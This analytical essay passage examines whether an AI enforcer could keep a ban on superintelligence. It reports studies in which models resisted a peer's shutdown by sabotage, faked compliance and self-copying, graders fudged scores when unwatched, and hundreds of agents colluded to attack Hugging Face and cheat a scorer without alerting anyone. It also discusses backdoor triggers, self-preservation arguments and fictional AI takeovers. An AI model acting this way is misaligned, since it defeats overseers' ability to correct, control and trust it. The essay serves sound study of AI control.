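*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers specified. CSER adds that people could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, although it might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

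This is a good answer for someone designing a safe AI, but less so for a gatekeeper, which has to judge programs that other people wrote. Some of those people will have made their programs as hard to understand as they can. The gatekeeper could overcome this by forbidding anyone to run a program until they have shown it to be safe.

The theorem doesn't exclude a rule of that kind, because the rule can wrongly reject safe programs as long as it never approves a dangerous one. The simplest version bans all computers, which prevents every dangerous program but also every useful one. A less drastic version stops every program after a fixed number of operations. Nobody can always predict whether a program will ever do something, but anyone with enough computing power can find out whether it does so within a billion steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

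A conservative rule will always forbid infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly forbade only a finite number, someone could list them as exceptions and would then have a perfect test, which Rice's theorem rules out. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, too many to check in practice.

No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that designers can build larger systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. The paper also calls for every AI to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. A gatekeeper that permitted only systems of this kind would be conservative but might still allow useful AI.

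At present this would forbid nearly everything. According to *Keep the Future Human*, such proofs work for fairly short programs and simple properties, though AI might extend them to much more complex ones. Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricted programs could not help with problems as hard as epidemics and poverty. That matters less to supporters of a gatekeeper, who have already decided to do without superintelligence. They have more reason to worry about whether anyone can prove the right property. A proof that a program will always obey a shutdown command does not show that its owner won't use it to design a superintelligence.

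### A test that is nearly always right

Suppose the builders want to allow more than a conservative rule would, and accept a test that makes occasional mistakes. In an invented example where violations are rare, the world carries out a million training runs a year, ten of them forbidden, and the gatekeeper's test correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of both permitted and forbidden runs.

| | Runs per year | Alarms | No alarm |
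|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 10 | about 10 | about 0.01 |
| Permitted | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

The test misses a forbidden run only about once a century. But permitted runs are so much more common than forbidden ones that it raises about 1,000 false alarms a year for every ten true ones, so an alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being true. For even half the alarms to be true, the test could wrongly flag no more than one permitted run in 100,000.

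This test would work very well with human review. Inspectors would examine about four cases per working day instead of a million runs, and could clear most cases with a visit or a few questions. A gatekeeper that acted on every alarm without human review would sabotage about a thousand innocent projects a year. If it also erased the researchers' memories, they could not complain, and nobody else would learn how often it was wrong.

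The gatekeeper could check its own work with a second test. If that test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, only about one innocent project a year would fail both, and the gatekeeper would still catch nearly all the forbidden ones. But independence is doubtful when the same AI designs both tests, because an unusual but harmless project could easily confuse both. People running forbidden projects would also try to make them look ordinary, so the gatekeeper might be much less than 99.9 per cent accurate on the ten runs that matter most.

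Nuclear warning systems have had a similar problem with false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. Tegmark lists him among the people without whom a global nuclear war might already have happened. Petrov could act on his doubts because he still decided whether to pass on the warning. A gatekeeper could discount a false alarm in a similar way only if its builders made it account for how rare real violations are.

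Even then, its response would need to suit weak evidence. Pausing a training run for a day on a 1 per cent suspicion seems reasonable, since the owner loses little and can resume, but destroying the laboratory does not. An enforcer without human review should therefore start with steps that it can undo. This works only if a dangerous run develops slowly enough for the enforcer to pause it and check again.

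### Least interference against certain prevention

Tegmark's goal has two parts, to prevent another superintelligence and to interfere as little as necessary. The word "necessary" puts prevention first, since the gatekeeper may interfere as much as prevention requires. In mathematical terms, it minimises interference subject to a condition:

*P*(another superintelligence) ≤ *ε*

where *P* is the probability that someone builds one and *ε* is the risk the gatekeeper may tolerate. The goal does not give a value for *ε*, yet most of what life under the gatekeeper would be like depends on it.

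With the same million training runs a year, the gatekeeper would face a hundred million runs in a century. If it may tolerate a 1 per cent risk over that time and leaves nearly all the runs alone, each can carry an average risk of only about one in ten billion. A researcher trying a new method could hardly offer that much assurance, and the gatekeeper might not be able to calculate so small a risk reliably. It would have to stop many projects because it did not understand them well enough.

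Tolerating less risk also means intervening earlier. The gatekeeper would disturb the fewest people by waiting until a system was about to become dangerous, but it would then have only one chance to stop that system. It could instead act when a group bought the hardware, when someone first tested the idea, or earlier still, by discouraging students from entering the field. Intervening earlier would give it more chances to correct a mistake, but would affect more people who would never have built anything dangerous. Spreading ideas against superintelligence, the mildest measure on Tegmark's list, would reach the entire population before anyone had done anything wrong.

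A defender could fairly answer that a superintelligence would need fewer precautions than a human police force. It might understand a project better than its designers do and stop it minutes before the danger point. Better judgement would reduce both missed projects and false alarms, so the same level of safety would restrict freedom less. But to judge so well, the gatekeeper would need detailed information about everyone's research, and collecting it is itself interference. For any given quality of judgement, a lower *ε* still means stopping more projects.

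If *ε* were zero, the gatekeeper's interventions would have no obvious limit. People who know mathematics and can make computers will always have some chance of building a superintelligence, and the gatekeeper could eliminate that chance only by taking away the knowledge, the machines or the people. The builders would therefore have to accept some risk of failure and choose a number for it before launch. Because the gatekeeper is meant to keep its goal permanently, they could not count on changing the number later if it proved too strict.

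## Whether an AI would apply the ban to itself and to other AIs

Goertzel gave his Nanny an inhibition against improving itself, while Tegmark's gatekeeper improves itself freely, a design that depends on its goal surviving. If an AI had its own reasons not to create anything more powerful than itself, its builders would have one fewer rule to get right. An economist and a law professor have each argued that many AIs would have such reasons.

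### Gans's paperclip maker

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI can always use more metal, so it eventually turns the whole planet into paperclips. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks how the AI would become powerful enough to do this.

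He models the world as a jungle, in which the strong can take everything from the weak at no cost and the weak cannot band together. Each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and holds resources *f*(*s*). The AI starts with no strength but can buy strength *y* at a cost *c*(*y*). It then takes whatever people weaker than *y* hold, which leaves it with

*F*(*y*) − *c*(*y*)

where *F*(*y*) is the total those people held. If every extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs, the AI keeps going until it owns everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 100 units spread evenly and that strength *y* costs 25*y*². Even the last bit of strength costs only half of what it brings in, so the AI goes all the way and has 75 units left for paperclips.

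Gans then adds two assumptions that reverse the result:

1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating it.

The paperclip maker now faces the same control problem with its creation that people faced with the paperclip maker. In Gans's definition, a creator has a control problem when three conditions hold: the new AI has different interests, it is stronger than its creator, and it wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker hold between them. An AI built to accumulate power meets all three. It would seize the paperclip maker's metal and use it to gain more power, so nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore never switches that AI on, because leaving it off lets the paperclip maker keep trading with people and make at least a few paperclips.

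This is narrower than a ban on self-improvement. The paperclip maker will still switch on AIs that only do research, because Gans assumes that they cannot seize anything. That assumption is doubtful, because an AI that researches computer security might learn how to break into other people's computers.

Gans also considers whether the paperclip maker could order its creation to fetch resources and hand them over. He answers that the creation could never be certain its job was done, so it would avoid switching itself off and might keep gathering power in case it needed more. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself without creating a separate agent, and bind its improved self to the original goal. If it could, the first calculation would apply again and the AI would take everything.

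### Salib's argument about successors

Salib (2024), who teaches law at the University of Houston, considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable, including the implicit one that the AI cannot solve alignment. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on them. Salib says that an AI would "fear" its successor, but he means this as a metaphor, and his argument only requires the AI to act as if it were afraid.

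The usual argument for AI risk is that a capable machine may end up with goals its makers did not intend, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and remove opposition. Salib points out that this also applies when the maker is an AI. Suppose a paperclip-making AI wants to train a better version of itself. It could give the successor a copy of its own programmed goal, but if that goal counts only the paperclips each machine makes itself, the two will compete for metal and the successor will win.

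The AI could instead have both machines earn their rewards from the same paperclip count, but this still might not work, because training can produce a goal that differs from the programmed one. An AI rewarded for making paperclips may come to value bending metal, and a successor that discovers a faster method may come to value casting it. The successor makes more paperclips, but an AI that values bending would see this as a waste of metal. Salib cites a real system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI could not easily copy its true goals into a successor either, because training spreads them across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

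Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself and aligning a successor. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore recognise the danger before it could avoid it, and would wait to improve itself. He predicts that progress will level off at about that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

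He also considers the case in which AIs learn to align their successors before they can improve themselves. They would then never need to pause, which sounds alarming. But this order is likely only if alignment is easier than AI research, and in that case people, who can already do AI research, would probably solve alignment soon.

The behaviour of AI systems so far gives the prediction little support. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain why one AI might threaten another. Yet the coding agents at Anthropic help to build their own successors. Salib could reply that people direct this work and that the agents may have no settled goals to protect, but being able to explain the danger is evidently not enough to stop an AI from helping.

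### When an AI would improve itself anyway

An AI might accept a risky successor if the possible gain were large enough. Let *q* be the probability that the AI keeps its successor under control, and let *k* be the factor by which a controlled successor would multiply what the AI achieves. If losing control means achieving nothing, an AI that maximises its expected results will create the successor when

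*q* × *k* > 1

Gans in effect sets *q*, the chance of controlling a successor, to zero, so no gain is large enough to justify the risk. But if a controlled successor would make a thousand times as many paperclips, a 1 per cent chance of control would be more than enough, since the AI would get ten times as many paperclips on average. An AI with an open-ended goal, like the one in Gans's example, is the most likely to accept such odds.

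An AI could often do better by solving alignment first, as Salib expects, but one whose developers plan to replace it in three months may not have time. If it refuses the gamble, it gets only three months of paperclips, so it has little to lose by accepting. Once it can reliably align a successor, the argument for restraint no longer applies. The successor would then share the AI's goals, which might not be the goals people wanted it to have.

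The AI might also become more powerful without changing its goals, by running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself. Salib argues that this could still go wrong because copies that each care only about their own output would compete, large groups can behave in ways that no member intended, and a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. These are real risks, but an AI has much less to fear from an exact copy than from a newly trained successor. An enforcer could become far more powerful by acquiring a thousand times as many chips, without ever altering its own program.

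An AI that was indifferent to its own survival would have less reason for restraint, but it might still have some. The metal-bending machine opposes its successor because of what would happen to the metal, so it would object even if it didn't mind being switched off. Salib accepts that an AI might gladly make way for a successor that shared its priorities perfectly. An AI trained to do what its users ask may not even need the successor to share its priorities, because users can ask it to help build the next model.

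### From restraint to enforcement

An enforcer has to stop other people's projects as well as its own. In Gans's model, the paperclip-making AI has a reason to do this, because it would lose its metal if anyone else built an AI that accumulated power. But it has no power itself and could gain it only by creating the kind of AI it wants to prevent, so it could enforce a ban only if people made it powerful from the start.

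Gans argues that an already powerful AI would also refuse to create a stronger one. But if it always had a use for more resources, it would take everyone else's without needing a successor. His model therefore supports using a powerful AI as an enforcer only if its goal needs few resources, and its builders would have to specify that goal correctly themselves.

Salib suggests that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might agree not to, and then prevent people from improving AI too. They could spoil research teams' data, damage their hardware or mislead them with false results. They would have reason to do this because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten them as well as people, and because people would probably stop running them once something better was available. Salib thinks AIs may cooperate better than people because they might be able to show one another their code,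 a copy can partly predict what another copy will do, and there may be very few of them at first.

An AI acting on the fear of being replaced would be a poor enforcer of the ban. It would resist a safer enforcer as firmly as a dangerous one, and it would resist retraining that corrected its goals. Once it could align a successor to itself, it would no longer have a reason to follow the ban, but it would still have every reason to impose it on everyone else. Nobody would have agreed to that exception. A guarantee that each generation of AI passes on to the next would require the same ability, so the discovery that made such guarantees reliable could also end the AI's restraint.

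### Models that protect other models

Gans and Salib both expect AIs to treat more powerful AIs as threats. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found that current models would sometimes protect other AIs from people. It tested models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and three Chinese developers (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1).

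The researchers gave each model a task and information about its past interactions with another AI, the "peer". Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, said the prompt did not mention protecting the peer, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). All eight models still took steps to prevent a peer's shutdown. Their methods included putting deliberate errors in their answers, changing system settings, pretending to comply and trying to copy the peer to another server.

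The highest rate was 99 per cent, which is little indication of how often a typical model did it. Models protected cooperative peers more, though they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

The situations were staged, and the results do not establish why the models acted as they did. A model might have learned to value other AIs, or it might have been imitating the loyalty people show to colleagues in its training text. The models are also no longer the newest, since OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. Salib writes about an AI creating a more capable successor, whereas these models had to decide whether to let people shut down an existing AI, so the results do not directly contradict him.

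In the experiment most relevant to an enforcer, one model graded another. Fortune reports that in some cases the grader pretended to be accurate when it thought people were watching and fudged the scores when it thought they were not. An inspector that did this would be worse than no inspector, because people would rely on its reports. The greater protection for cooperative peers also suggests a way to evade a ban, since an inspector might treat an AI that had worked helpfully with it for years more leniently than one it had not worked with.

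### What hundreds of agents did at OpenAI

A few months later, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale without researchers planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and most of the attackers seem to have wanted information that would help them cheat OpenAI's automated scorer.

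The agents coordinated well enough to support Salib's view that AIs can cooperate, although some of their joint work ended in conflict. They divided up tasks and passed on notes when time was running out. Some risked their own chance of success to gather information for the others. One decided to do so after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero". An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might reason the same way about creating a risky successor.

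However, the agents were similar to one another. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took part in the investigation. He writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main model was an internal OpenAI one, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Many agents were therefore copies of one another, and Salib expects copies to cooperate more easily. METR suggests that this similarity may explain how the agents understood each other's cryptic messages so quickly.

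The agents seldom restrained one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but only one clearly refused to take part. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to private data, another agent vetoed the plan, and the first obeyed. So one AI can stop another, at least when the other asks first.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

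None of the 700 attackers alerted anyone. If each had had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would have been about 99.9 per cent. Either each agent's chance was far lower than that, or the agents tended to stay silent for the same reasons. If a thousand copies of one model enforced the ban, they could likewise all overlook the same violation.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators spent only six days on the premises. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the investigators saw only small tests of this kind.

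They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR had earlier asked that full investigations cover this question, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answer matters to anyone building an AI enforcer, because a fault in one model's training would be easier to avoid than a tendency shared by most models.

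An AI trained to police others might behave quite differently. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software and had not made reporting part of their task. An enforcer's builders would make reporting part of its task and give it a simple way to contact people, which might prevent many of the failures to report. But they would probably start from a model similar to those in these studies, so they could not assume that it would report its peers.

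Developers could test an enforcer AI by letting it work alongside copies of itself for several months, then having one copy break the rules. If the enforcer didn't report the violation, they would know not to use it. If it did, they would still have to worry that it had recognised the test, since some graders in Song's study behaved well only when they thought people were watching.

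## How advanced AI could keep a ban in force for centuries

A developer can test an enforcer for a few months, but an indefinite ban depends on how the enforcer behaves long after its builders have died. The idea that AI could keep a society stable for that long had little support at first. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, counted it among the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could refer readers only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

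Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) then gave a much fuller defence in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say much less about whether anyone would do it. The AI would have to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it would not have to be superintelligent, which matters for an enforcer that is not allowed to improve itself.

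### What brings institutions down

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in the version released by the research organisation Forethought, looks at why governments have failed to last. Many were overthrown by foreigners. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

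Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that mortality matters this much, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

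New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Even people who want to obey their founders may not know how. Writing preserves a founder's words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never heard of. Later readers have to guess, and over time their guesses can change what the words mean in practice.

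Rulers also depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can join a coup or stand aside while others carry one out.

### Exact copies and a loyal workforce

An institution run by AI could in principle avoid all these problems. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that its founders could store their purpose in a mind instead of a text. The mind might be a scan of a founder's brain running on a computer, or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could start it up and ask it questions.

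Comparing digital copies also makes it possible to correct errors in them. If each copy of a stored instruction has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. Keeping the copies on different continents protects against losing them all to one fire or earthquake. But exact copying also preserves any mistakes in the original mandate.

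The harder problem is keeping the institution acting on the stored purpose. An AI that works for decades has to learn new facts and habits. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning could change them. The institution could therefore often restart its AI workers from a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, show each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. It would have reason to suspect that the goals had drifted if the answer depended on the order, or if a fresh copy rejected an accurate summary of what a more experienced copy now wanted.

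Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that testing could miss an AI that behaves well until it sees something its testers could not produce. For example, multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but finding them from the product can be practically impossible. An AI could wait for someone to show it the two primes before turning against the institution. Its supervisors could watch it more closely whenever it met an unfamiliar input, or search its internal workings for such a trigger, but nobody knows whether future AI systems will be transparent enough for this.

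Lastly, AI could replace the people rulers depend on. If AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, a general strike would not stop the institution, and there would be no human soldiers to change sides. People might still be able to change the institution's course by voting, but only if its founders had given them that right.

### What the argument assumes

The founders must first solve alignment, at least for AI of roughly human ability. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be easier than the general problem. The institution could spend heavily on understanding each system, because it could forbid competitors from using cheaper, unaligned ones. The systems' goals would also only need to be close enough to the founders' own. These are good reasons, though nobody can align such AI today.

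They also assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's major powers set it up together. This is a large assumption for a ban, because it rules out the threat of foreign attack and leaves out the years in which rivals could still stop the institution from becoming dominant.

Given both assumptions, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology to avoid surprises. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. Usable resources will eventually run out, and there may be physical events nobody can predict.

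Cyberattacks and drift threaten a ban meant to last centuries much more than natural disasters do. A cyberattack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world that it could not do in a divided one. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they say they cannot rule out every source of drift. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century, and an AI with nuclear power could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike.

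### Applying an old rule to new inventions

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They note that the enforcer would not have to judge every borderline case as the founders would, provided it stopped all flagrant violations and seldom disrupted ordinary life. A ban on self-improvement leaves less room for error, because even a small, borderline project could start runaway self-improvement. The boundary is also hard to draw even at the start, as Tegmark's gatekeeper illustrates.

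Suppose the founders forbid any AI from designing a better AI. A hundred and fifty years later, a hospital grows living brain tissue that diagnoses diseases and has started to suggest better ways of growing such tissue. To decide whether the ban covers the tissue, the enforcer could wake ten copies of the stored judge and teach each the biology by a different route. If all ten gave the same answer, it would probably be close to what the founders would have wanted.

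If the judges split six to four, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not ideal. For this enforcer, that would nearly always mean forbidding the project. Over several centuries, the ban could grow to cover much of medicine and computing without anyone rewriting the mandate.

The methods that catch drift could also block justified changes of mind. Suppose that after eighty years researchers prove that one kind of self-improving AI is safe, and the experienced judges accept the proof. Fresh copies, which lack those eighty years of mathematics, might see only that the experienced judges now approve of what they were built to prevent. The enforcer would then reset the judges who had understood the proof.

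Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Any condition for ending a ban would have to be one of these from the start, because the safeguards would be designed to block attempts to add one later.

### Staying ahead without improving

An enforcer may fail to understand what a more capable AI is doing, so Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might have to keep the most advanced AI for itself, possibly by forbidding anything better. A ban on self-improvement would do this. It would also make the enforcer easier to test, since an AI can usually detect deception by another that is no more capable than itself.

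The arrangement is circular, though, because the enforcer can safely go without improving itself only as long as it stops everyone else from building a better AI. If it missed one, its own rule would forbid it to improve itself and catch up.

The AI enforcing the ban could still run more copies of itself. According to Finnveden and colleagues, about $10 an hour was enough in 2022 to rent chips with probably at least the computing power of a human brain. If a human-level AI could run on those chips, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching a million AI researchers and chip engineers would cost $88 billion, which a world institution could afford, but watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become far cheaper, but a ban that also froze chip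 design would prevent much of that fall in price. If prices stayed at their 2022 level, the enforcer would have to choose whom to watch, and challengers would try to pass as people it wasn't watching.

More watchers also don't help if none of them understands a new method. The enforcer could stop research in neighbouring fields, such as mathematics and neuroscience, before a dangerous method appeared. Finnveden and colleagues describe a complete halt to technological progress as an extreme option for an institution that fears drift. Alternatively, the enforcer could upgrade itself in small steps, with many copies of the old version checking each decision of a slightly stronger one. This would help it keep pace with new methods, but it is authorised self-improvement, and each step could change the enforcer's mandate.

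### A calculation: how long would the ban last?

As a simplification, suppose that the ban has the same chance *p* of failing every year. The chance that it survives for *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^*t*

If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it is still in force falls just below one half after 69 years.

| Yearly chance of failure | Failure more likely than not after | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
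|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 98% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | about 693,000 years | 99.98% | 99.9% |

A yearly risk of failure of 1 per cent would be quite good for a human government. It gives an average life of about a century, roughly as long as the Aztec empire lasted. Small risks also add up, so an enforcer with ten independent ways to fail, each with a chance of one in a thousand per year, would have a total yearly risk of about 1 per cent.

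A ban can last indefinitely only if its failure rate keeps falling fast enough, because at any constant rate above zero, however low, it will almost certainly fail in the end. If the rate started at 1 per cent a year and halved every fifty years, the ban would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could gradually become more stable as it gained experience, which would give it a falling rate of this kind, although people who want to evade the ban would gain experience too.

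A century without a failure would not prove that the ban's annual failure rate was low. A ban with a 3 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century, so such a record would mainly rule out rates above 3 per cent. Establishing a rate as low as 0.01 per cent with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without a failure. The founders would therefore have to rely on their understanding of the design before they had much chance to see whether it worked.

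### Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with conflicting values could jointly design an AI that embodies a compromise, and give it the military power to enforce that compromise. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe such an AI, Consensus-1, in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings when a committee decides what to do about Agent-4, an OpenBrain model that seems to be working against its makers, and Consensus-1 appears in both.

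In the ending where the race continues, America and China have both filled their arsenals with AI-designed weapons by 2029. Their superintelligences propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want both countries and everyone else to flourish. The replacement takes place under international monitoring. But both superintelligences are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is really a compromise between the two of them. It gathers power until mid-2030 and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

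In this ending, the AI never enforces a ban on self-improvement, and people have no good reason to trust it. Monitors can confirm which AI the chips are running, but this doesn't show what its goals are.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain rebuilds its AI so that people can read most of its reasoning. A later and less transparent model, Safer-4, turns out to be aligned. In July 2028, China's DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and offers a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They also write a peace treaty to show the public. Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements, and its duty to do so will override any later order or attempt to retrain it.

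New chips will run only Consensus-1, or perhaps any AI that complies with the treaty, since the text describes them both ways. The AIs don't have to find every old chip. Once most of the chips in both countries are enforcing the treaty, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other country. This cleverly makes the promise hard to break, and it resembles the dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume. But the treaty does not stop AI from advancing, and the story later refers to an "ever-evolving" successor called Safer-∞.

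The Americans are right to trust Consensus-1 in this ending, but partly by luck. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, but AIs had written most of the evidence that Safer-4 was safe, and its makers could not have discovered that this evidence was wrong until it was too late. Consensus-1 works as its designers intended, but the Chinese leaders who agreed to it hear only about the public treaty, not the bargain it enforces. DeepCent-2 had passed their tests, though American diplomats pointed out that it might have sabotaged those tests. Around 2030, China's own AI systems help to overthrow its government.

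Kokotajlo's team presents all this as a forecast rather than a recommendation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### A ban on AI research, enforced for a year

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, features Consensus-1 again. This time it helps to enforce a ban on AI research, though only briefly.

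In this version, Agent-4 escapes before its makers shut it down, and more than a dozen governments start to use it. It allies itself with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI. Together they have enough weapons to threaten a terrible war, but they give themselves only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they negotiate with Elara-3, an aligned American AI. Under the deal, Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the last quarter. The public learns only of an arms control treaty that halts AI development. Consensus-1 is again meant to enforce both the public treaty and the secret bargain.

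The transition is the most fragile period. The AIs estimate that making enough of the new chips will take nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Inspectors from several countries work inside the data centres, and intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing below 5 per cent of the total. Consensus-1 starts work in the spring of 2028 and runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of the year. A "speed limit" on AI development then replaces the ban.

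The ban lasts about a year, and much of its enforcement relies on people and crude physical measures. But Consensus-1 is still making sure decades later that each party gets its share of space.

In the scenario, many world leaders wrongly trust Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the AIs advising them, and their main alternative is war. All three reasons could apply to a real enforcer designed by superintelligences. Even the AIs that built Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that it has the goals they wanted. Finnveden and colleagues' version is more promising here because people would have a better chance of checking an enforcer built from human-level AI.

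The two scenarios are weak evidence that anything like Consensus-1 would exist. The second borrows the idea from the first; its author had tried two other endings, one without it and one in which it served many nations. Both endings had problems, and the author does not know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. Kokotajlo thought the events unfolded a bit too fast and too optimistically, though he said that similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises simulating such crises.

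### Punishing defectors afterwards

Consensus-1 has to exist before it can enforce anything, but Manheim (2026) suggests in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that a superintelligence nobody has built yet could help enforce a ban now.

He starts from the temptation to cheat, since whoever secretly broke a treaty and built a friendly superintelligence could gain an enormous advantage. But an AI with roughly human values would understand treachery. If companies, governments and the public had widely agreed that nobody should profit from breaking such a treaty, the AI could refuse to reward its makers, or punish them. Would-be defectors would know this in advance and have less reason to start. Publishing the agreement early and widely would make it hard to keep out of the AI's training data.

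Manheim wants the punishment to exceed the advantage gained, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *q* be the defector's estimate of the chance that the AI will enforce the agreement, *G* the gain if it doesn't, and *L* the penalty if it does. Defection is worthwhile, leaving aside its other costs, when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

If the penalty is twice the gain, a potential defector who estimates *q* at more than one third will not defect. If the AI only withholds the reward, *L* is zero and defecting is still worthwhile unless the defector is certain to gain nothing.

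The proposal is cheap because it needs no inspectors or new machines, and it could support any treaty people manage to agree on. Manheim hopes it would shift incentives "at least marginally" away from the most dangerous choices, but he does not claim it would make anyone safe.

Its main weakness is that a government tempted to break the agreement would also build the AI that decides whether to honour it. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals would try to build an AI that followed its orders, and such an AI could know all about the agreement and ignore it. Manheim accepts that this is possible, but replies that building an AI with no regard for promises or shared norms would be disastrous for its makers too. That may be true, but it would not deter a government that was confident of controlling its AI.

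A friendly AI might also decline to punish anyone, because the treaty would already have failed by the time the AI existed, and harming its makers would not undo that. To punish them anyway, it would have to be firmly disposed to punish past treachery even when this did no further good, and training a superintelligence to impose disproportionate penalties on people seems dangerous in itself. It would also have to decide who broke the agreement first, which may be hard if each side says it cheated only because the other did.

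The threat could not deter a laboratory that crossed the line by accident or believed its project was allowed. The ban was also supposed to prevent a misaligned superintelligence, but if one were built, nobody could count on it to enforce the agreement.

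## Bans enforced by governments: the MIRI draft agreement and AI 2040

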